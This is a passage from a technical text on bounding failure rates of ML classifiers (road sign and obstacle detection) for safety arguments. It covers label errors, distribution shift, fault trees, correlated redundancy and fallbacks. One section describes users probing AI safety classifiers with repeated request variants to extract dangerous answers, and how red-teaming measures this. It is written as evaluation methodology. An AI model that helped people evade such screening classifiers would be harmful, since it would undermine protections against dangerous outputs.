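A test that can be stopped at any time needs about a quarter more cases here. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* checked a test of this kind on 8,000 simulated series of 500 tasks, with the true success rate set exactly at the required minimum. Across six betting strategies, at most 4.7% of the series passed by mistake.

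If the failure probability stays the same, later failures do not invalidate a pass, because Ville's inequality applies to the whole series. If failures become frequent after the test ends, conditions may have changed.

### Wrong labels

Suppose the sign reader may misread at most 1 speed limit sign in 1,000, and its developers test it on 10,000 signs, 0.5% of which are mislabeled. Even a perfect reader would disagree with 50 labels, so the 95% bound would be 0.0063, more than six times the limit.

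The developers will notice this when they inspect the apparent failures and find that the reader was right. Correcting these labels is legitimate, but it removes only the errors that make the reader look worse. Some wrong labels will match a wrong answer, for example when a person and the reader both take a dirty 80 for a 30. If one in five wrong labels hides a failure in this way, the test overlooks 10 failures in 10,000 signs, which uses up the whole limit. In general,

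$$p \le p_{\text{disagree}} + \eta$$

where $p_{\text{disagree}}$ is the probability that the reader's answer differs from the label, and $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels. With $\eta$ at 0.005 and no further evidence about the wrong labels, no test of any size can support a limit of 0.001.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 15 popular language model benchmarks for label errors and flawed questions. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. Among 300 simple maths problems from one benchmark, they removed 27 as badly written and corrected 3 answers. On most of the benchmarks, label errors and flawed questions explained more than half of the apparent failures, but they had also concealed real failures. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method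 misses any flawed question on which all the models agree with the given answer.

Finding hidden failures requires checking labels that the classifier agrees with. To show at 95% confidence that hidden failures affect at most 1 sign in 10,000, the developers would have to recheck about 30,000 randomly chosen signs without finding one. A test set of 10,000 signs is smaller than that, so they may as well recheck every label. However, *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling may leave errors in place or add new ones. In one of its datasets, a collection of food photographs, 18.5% of the labels are wrong.

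Having two people label each sign helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because both are likely to misread a blurred sign. With independent errors, two people who are each wrong 0.5% of the time would both be wrong about 1 in 40,000 signs. It is better to give them information that the sign classifier lacked, such as a later frame taken closer to the sign. The obstacle classifier needs a further check, because an obstacle that the labeller overlooks never enters its test set. The developers could look for such obstacles in the radar data.

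### Conditions that change after the test

A bound holds only for the operational profile that the test sampled. Suppose the obstacle classifier misses 9 of 9,000 obstacles by day and 20 of 1,000 at night. The 95% bound for this mixture is 0.0040. The delivery van that meets half its obstacles at night has an estimated failure probability of 0.0105, so the bound is very probably false for the van.

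If the developers know the new mixture, they can reweight the results. They calculate a bound for each group at 97.5% confidence, which gives 0.0019 by day and 0.0307 at night. Averaging these bounds, weighted by the van's share of obstacles in each group, gives an overall bound of 0.0163 at 95% confidence. After reweighting, the 10,000 obstacles estimate the van's failure rate only about as precisely as 2,100 from its own profile would.

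Reweighting is valid only if the obstacles the van meets at night are as hard for its classifier as the night obstacles in the test, and if the test included every condition the van will meet. If the test included no fog, reweighting its results can't provide an estimate of how the classifier performs in fog.

When the developers cannot name the groups, they can train a second classifier to distinguish test inputs from inputs in use, and derive the weights from its scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that this failed for classifiers that check text for safety. The second classifier separated the two sets of inputs perfectly, so every weight fell to the permitted minimum and the reweighting had no effect. Perfect separation is a clear sign that the developers need a new test.

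A vehicle can also check for unfamiliar inputs while it drives, as the uncertainty wrapper does with its GPS position. In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues compare the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data, using measures such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the distance is large, the vehicle hands control to a driver or a fallback system. Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* describes applications to traffic signs and person detection.

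Such a monitor needs no labels, but it needs many inputs to detect a change reliably. A change that affects 1 input in 20 can move the cumulative distribution by at most 0.05. With about 740 inputs, chance alone produces a gap at least that large 5% of the time, so a smaller sample could not reliably reveal the change. The distance is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. On one artificial dataset, two of the measures that Aslansefat and colleagues tried greatly overestimated the accuracy of a simple classifier. No comparison of inputs can detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs look the same.

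Error rates can rise sharply when conditions change. *The Cost of Adaptivity* (2026) added increasing noise to small photographs, and the average error rate of a deliberately simple classifier rose from 38.5% to 77.8%.

Calibration does not solve the problem. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a new medical scanner. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, equal to about a tenth of its size, improved calibration. With these pictures, simple temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for changed conditions. But improving calibration under the new conditions often worsened it under the old ones.

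Petej tested a correction that keeps adjusting the probabilities as true labels arrive. In his experiment with swapped labels, it reduced the average calibration error from 0.181 to 0.132 with Platt scaling and from 0.187 to 0.142 with isotonic regression. With unchanged data, the corrected errors were only 0.041 and 0.024.

The most direct check is to label cases from actual use and keep counting failures. The betting test also works in reverse, to detect when the failure probability has risen above its limit. But if the probability doubles from 0.0005 to 0.001, detection typically takes about 15,500 labelled obstacles, or 155,000 hours of driving at one obstacle every ten hours. Pai therefore suggests describing the operating conditions carefully and considering how long they are likely to remain stable. A safety argument can include this period and a requirement to retest when it ends.

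### Users who try to cause failures

Some users change the operational profile on purpose. For example, AI companies use classifiers to block dangerous requests to their models. A person who wants a dangerous answer can try many versions of a request, learn from each refusal, and reuse or share whatever works. If a classifier fails on one harmful request in a million, random testing will probably miss that request, but a determined user might find it and could then send it repeatedly. The failure probability therefore depends on users' skill and persistence, and there is no fixed profile from which to draw a test set.

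*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's evaluation of its screening classifiers, measures the two kinds of error differently. It assesses how well the system stops harmful requests through red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system, and reports the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries and the average hours needed to find one. For unnecessary refusals, it reports the share of real traffic that each system refused in its first week of use.

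A Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply to the rate per thousand queries, because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones and the rate depends on who took part and how hard they tried. The rate also depends on which queries are counted. The evaluation included only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the programme for other purposes. These measures are useful for comparing systems under similar attack, and the hours indicate how much effort an attacker needs.

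The refusal rate is closer to an ordinary test result, because most users are not trying to be refused. Developers can calculate an upper bound for it if they account for the dependence between requests from the same user. However, a bound calculated from one week of data covers only that week's traffic.

Developers can make a statistical claim about attacks if they count attackers instead of queries. Suppose 60 testers, drawn at random from a defined group, each work independently for 40 hours and none succeeds. The developers can then claim with 95% confidence that at most 4.9% of people in that group would succeed in the same time. The claim does not extend to more skilled attackers, longer attempts or people who share what they learn. Even a low success rate may be unsafe if others can copy a single successful attack.

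## Using the bound in a system-level safety argument

Once the developers have an upper bound for the classifier, other engineers combine it with figures for the brakes, the radar and the rest of the vehicle. They can do this correctly only if the developers state in the claim exactly what the bound covers.

### What the claim must state

Suppose the obstacle classifier has detected all 6,000 obstacles in a test. A usable claim might read:

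> Version 4.2 of the obstacle classifier, with a braking threshold of 0.31, misses at most 5 in 10,000 of the obstacles the delivery van meets on its approved routes, except in fog or snow. This is a 95% Clopper-Pearson bound from 0 misses in 6,000 obstacles.

The safety argument then needs evidence for each part:

| Part | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The classifier does not signal an obstacle over 20 cm high in time for the van to stop | Hazard analysis, rules for judging each test case |
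| Operational profile | Obstacles on the approved routes, half of them at night | Six months of route records |
| Version | Weights, calibration curve, threshold, camera and image software | Checksums of the tested and installed files |
| Method | One-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, test length fixed beforehand | Dated test plan |
| Confidence level | 95% for this bound alone | List of all bounds in the argument |
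| Independence | One test case per obstacle, each from a separate journey | Times and places of recording |
| Labels | No missed obstacle counted as detected | Second check against radar data |
| Unseen data | Nobody used the test set for training, calibration or selection | Log of every evaluation |

Kläs and colleagues warn that doing whatever is reasonably practicable about data quality is rarely enough, because the remaining defects can still be too large to ignore. The calculation in the safety argument should therefore include an estimate of their size.

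Compare a defective claim about the same classifier:

> Tests on 60,000 images show with 95% confidence that the obstacle detector is 99.95% accurate.

A reviewer cannot tell whether the images include clear roads, where the classifier has no obstacle to miss, or whether they are ten frames of each of 6,000 obstacles. The "95% confidence" could be an average score. The claim gives no failure count, so nobody can recalculate the bound. It also gives no version number, so the developers could replace the network without changing the claim.

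### Fault trees

A fault tree shows which combinations of component failures cause a system failure. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) reports that engineers first used one in 1961 to analyse a missile launch control system. The system failure, or "top event", is at the top, and the "basic events" that cause it are the leaves. Any one input to an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while an AND gate requires all of its inputs.

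In the obstacle example, the top event is a collision. It happens if the brakes or steering fail, or if the camera's classifier misses the obstacle and the radar also fails to stop the vehicle. Two rules give the probability:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A), \qquad P(A \text{ or } B) \le P(A) + P(B)$$

Here $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ has happened. If the classifier misses 5 obstacles in 10,000 and the radar fails in 1 in 100 of those misses, the AND gate gives a probability of 5 in a million per obstacle that both fail. Allowing another 5 in a million for brakes and steering brings the total to 1 in 100,000 per obstacle. With one obstacle every ten hours, this equals the budget of one collision per million hours.

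For larger trees, engineers list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. Jahanian's example, a safety function with three sensors, two valves and some electronics, has seven. One, the failure of both valves, accounts for 95% of the total probability of 0.000045.

A fault tree can include classifier failures as well as hardware failures. In the fault tree for the airport sign detector, Pai includes insufficient performance of the learned component as a basic event alongside random hardware failures.

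### Confidence levels in a fault tree

In a fault tree with only AND and OR gates, a higher failure probability at a leaf cannot make the top event less likely. Engineers can therefore enter upper bounds at the leaves and get an upper bound for the top event, provided that all the leaf bounds hold and the calculations at AND gates account for dependence between inputs. A tree with NOT gates may need lower bounds at some leaves.

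As with the score bins, the chances of error add up. If two bounds each hold at 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence, even if the tests are dependent. For ten bounds, the guarantee falls to 50%, or about 60% if the tests are independent.

These are minimum levels, because the top-event bound can still hold when one leaf bound is slightly too low. But combining ten 95% leaf bounds does not guarantee a 95% bound on the top event. That guarantee requires 99.5% confidence for each leaf, which takes about 77% more failure-free tests than 95% confidence in the same limit.

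*Confidence-Aware Fault Trees* (Günther, Vollmer and Liggesmeyer, 2024) includes confidence levels in the fault tree so that the tree can use bounds from machine learning components. The paper describes the method as a parallel or double application of the fault tree, because the engineer must track the confidence levels as well as the failure bounds.

Tracking both the bound and its confidence is useful when a system fails only if two detectors both fail (an AND gate). Suppose independent tests give each detector a failure probability bound of 0.01 at 95% confidence. If the detectors also fail independently in use, the probability that both fail is at most 0.0001, but this claim needs both bounds to hold, so its confidence is only about 90%. The weaker claim that both fail with probability at most 0.01 needs only one of the bounds to hold, because the pair cannot fail more often than either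 detector alone. This claim has 99.75% confidence and does not require the detectors to fail independently in use.

Günther and colleagues compare their method with probabilistic fault trees, which have a probability distribution at each leaf. A further option is to enter a single number that already includes the doubt, as Günther and Liggesmeyer intended for theirs. Suppose any of ten components can cause a system failure, and each has passed 6,000 independent tests without a failure. The options then give:

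| At the leaves | Result for the system | Meaning of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% bounds | 0.0050 | Upper bound at 50% confidence |
| 99.5% bounds | 0.0088 | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
| Distributions from uniform priors | 0.0026 | 95% probability of being below this value, if the priors are justified |
| Single numbers | 0.016 | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |

Distributions and single numbers avoid the loss of confidence, but both depend on prior beliefs. Multiplying them at an AND gate also assumes that the uncertainties about the two components are independent. If both tests used the same faulty labels, both estimates could be too low.

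The developers can make better use of these tests than any of the four options does. If the ten failure probabilities added up to more than 0.0005, there would be less than a 5% chance of all 60,000 tests succeeding. The developers can therefore claim a system bound of 0.0005 at 95% confidence, a tenth of the first result in the table. They must plan this calculation beforehand, and it is this simple only if no component fails. If some components are tested more than others, the one with the fewest tests determines the bound.

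### Redundancy and common failures

An AND gate can make a system look extremely safe, because multiplying two small probabilities gives a much smaller one. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies this multiplication to driverless freight trains. Each detection module has two channels, preferably one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.04, the module misses it with probability 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016, and three modules together miss it with probability 0.0016³. At two obstacles a day, this gives 3.4 dangerous misses in 10 billion hours, which is below the tolerable rate of 1 in 10 million hours.

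The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the channels fail independently. Suppose that all six channels miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. The system would then miss an obstacle about once every 12,000 hours, more than 800 times the tolerable rate. To meet the target, the channels can jointly miss at most 1.2 obstacles in a million. Showing this by testing alone would require 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss, or about 3,400 years of operation for one train.

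Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of independence. For each image, they identify the pixels that determined each channel's answer and check whether the two sets are statistically related. This is weak evidence about joint misses, because two good detectors should both respond to the pixels that show the obstacle, and two detectors that respond to different pixels can still both fail on a dark image. Gleirscher and colleagues also note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this use of redundancy only for random hardware faults, and would instead certify the system under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products.

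Several studies give reasons to expect common failures:

- *Hard inputs.* *Trivial or impossible* (2021) found that neural networks agree in their errors on photographs far more than independent models would, because some images are hard for all of them. Changing the architecture made little more difference than random variation in the hardware.
- *Shared training data.* In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), different architectures trained on the same images had more errors in common than one architecture trained on two different image collections.
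- *High accuracy.* *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

Different training data therefore seem to help more than a different architecture, but *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) warns that developers cannot assume independence even when networks use different sources of data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment with programs written by twelve AI models, in which a majority vote of five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed.

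A numerical example shows how hard inputs cause common failures. Suppose 2% of obstacles are hard to see, and each of two classifiers misses 40% of these but only 0.2% of the rest. Each then misses about 1% of all obstacles. Multiplying the averages suggests that both miss 1 obstacle in 10,000. But even if their misses are independent within each group, the true probability is

$$0.02 \times 0.4^2 + 0.98 \times 0.002^2 \approx 0.0032$$

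This is 32 times as high. If engineers know nothing about the dependence, they can claim only that the joint miss probability is no higher than the lower of the two individual bounds. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) uses this kind of calculation in a fault tree for a pressure tank, and compares independence, partly known dependence and unknown dependence.

Developers can avoid assuming that the classifiers fail independently by running both on the same test cases and calculating a Clopper-Pearson bound from the joint misses, but this takes many tests. They would need to show that the radar misses at most 1 in 100 of the obstacles that the camera's classifier misses. At 95% confidence, this takes 299 such obstacles with no radar misses. A camera classifier that misses 5 obstacles in 10,000 would produce 299 misses in about 600,000 obstacles, which is as many as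 the developers would need to test without a radar. The radar makes the vehicle safer, but a smaller test is enough only if other evidence shows that the radar detects what the camera misses. Such evidence could include the fact that radar does not depend on daylight.

The rule for combining the classifiers also needs testing. *The Statistical Assessment of Bayes-"sub"optimal Binary Machine Learning Classifier Risk* (Salako, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) studies such rules for diagnosing pneumonia and finding defects in concrete. It finds that limited training and validation data restrict how confident developers can be that a combination is the best one.

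### Adding runtime measures to the test result

Kläs and colleagues combine the test result with measures that work while the vehicle is driving. In their stop sign example, let $p_{\text{test}}$ be the upper bound on missed signs, $o$ the share of demands outside the tested scope, $d$ the share of misses for which the recogniser gives a warning, and $g$ the share of out-of-scope demands that the vehicle detects. The probability of a miss without a warning is then at most

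$$p_{\text{test}}\,(1-o)(1-d) + o\,(1-g)$$

Kläs and colleagues use $1-o-d$ instead of the two factors, which makes the result slightly too low, but the difference is negligible here. The table shows the highest test bound allowed by a total limit of 0.002. The last column assumes that 0.1% of the test labels are wrong and that every wrong label hides a miss.

| Evidence included | Highest permitted test bound | With 0.1% wrong labels |
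|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.05% of demands are out of scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| The recogniser also warns of at least 30% of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| The vehicle also detects 49.5% of out-of-scope demands | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The 30% figure is a lower confidence bound, based on warnings for 85 of about 200 misses. The 49.5% figure assumes that half the out-of-scope demands occur outside Germany and that GPS detects 99% of those. Kläs and colleagues also recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs but leave them out of the calculation. Nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so nobody can measure how much of it such a detector would catch.

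The calculation combines a bound on misses with a bound on warnings, each at 99.99% confidence. Kläs and colleagues also state 99.99% for the result, but the two bounds together guarantee only 99.98%. If the warnings are active during the test, it is simpler to count the misses that occurred without a warning. With 115 such misses in 100,000 images, the Clopper-Pearson bound is about 0.0016 at 99.99% confidence, compared with about 0.0018 from the separate bounds. Separate bounds are useful when the evidence comes from different tests.

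### Refusals and the fallback

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) compares nine designs for classifiers that refuse to answer when they are likely to be wrong. One checks the input for anomalies, another rejects answers that took an unusual amount of time to compute, and a third passes refused inputs to a series of backup classifiers. In the paper's experiments, checking the input worked well for systems that can tolerate many refusals, while the backup design was better for accuracy.

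A refusal can replace a wrong answer or a correct one. In the earlier test of 10,000 speed limit signs, the reader misread 40. With a threshold of 0.95, it would have refused 1,500 signs, including 38 of those 40. This removes 95% of the errors, but more than 97% of the refusals replace correct readings.

The right response to a refusal depends on the system. Khokhar and colleagues explain that a car may brake or check another source, and that railway systems treat a component that produces no output for several cycles as faulty and switch to a safe state. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, however. Backup classifiers may refuse the same inputs, so Khokhar and colleagues propose measuring how often this happens.

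In the fault tree, a refusal leads to an AND gate: harm results if the reader refuses and the fallback fails. Suppose the developers fixed the threshold of 0.95 beforehand, and the limit for the whole function is 0.001. The 2 undetected errors in 10,000 signs give a 95% bound of 0.00063. The 95% bound on the share of refusals is 0.156. The fallback may then fail on at most

$$\frac{0.001 - 0.00063}{0.156} \approx 0.0024$$

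of the refused signs. The developers can show this at 95% confidence with about 1,260 refused signs and no fallback failures. They must use refused signs because these may be harder for the fallback too. The argument now depends on three 95% bounds, so its guaranteed confidence is only 85%.

### After retraining

After retraining a network, the developers must count its failures again on fresh test data. They must also repeat any measurements that depended on which inputs the old network got wrong, such as how often a miss came with a warning, how often the radar succeeded after a camera miss, and how often the fallback succeeded after a refusal. Gleirscher and colleagues also repeat their verification after retraining, because retraining may change how the network groups images.

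Changing the camera, the image compression or the threshold can invalidate the bound even if the network's weights stay the same. The hazard budget, route records and structure of the fault tree may still be valid after such a change. A Bayesian argument can also give the old results some weight if there is evidence that the change did no harm.

As with choosing among 20 models, repeated attempts need a correction, even if each uses fresh data. If the developers retrain and test ten classifiers whose failure probabilities are all just above the limit, the chance that at least one passes a 95% test can reach 40%. The developers should therefore report the failed attempts in the safety argument and divide the test's permitted 5% error probability among all planned attempts.

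### Field data that would overturn the claim

The developers should decide before deployment which observations would make them withdraw the claim. If the classifier's miss rate is at most 5 in 10,000 and misses are independent, the chance of 11 or more misses in the first 10,000 obstacles is at most 1.4%. A joint miss by camera and radar in the first 1,000 obstacles would be stronger evidence against the claim, because its chance is at most 0.5% if the claimed joint rate of 5 in a million is correct. After either observation, the developers should withdraw the claim and investigate, and the vehicle should drive under stricter limits in the meantime.

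A low count in the field is weaker evidence, because a vehicle does not record an obstacle that none of its sensors detected. The developers need another source, such as radar data, human review of randomly selected recordings, or reports of collisions and near misses.

The claim can also stop holding without a recorded miss, for example if the van starts to meet most of its obstacles at night or refuses far more images than in the test. Dong and colleagues propose continuously monitoring the key parameters of their reliability model. Kläs and colleagues assume that the out-of-scope share grows over time as new types of sign and road user appear, which gives the claim an expiry date. With a test bound of 0.0012, a total limit of 0.002 and no runtime measures, the claim expires when out-of-scope situations reach about 0.08% of demands.
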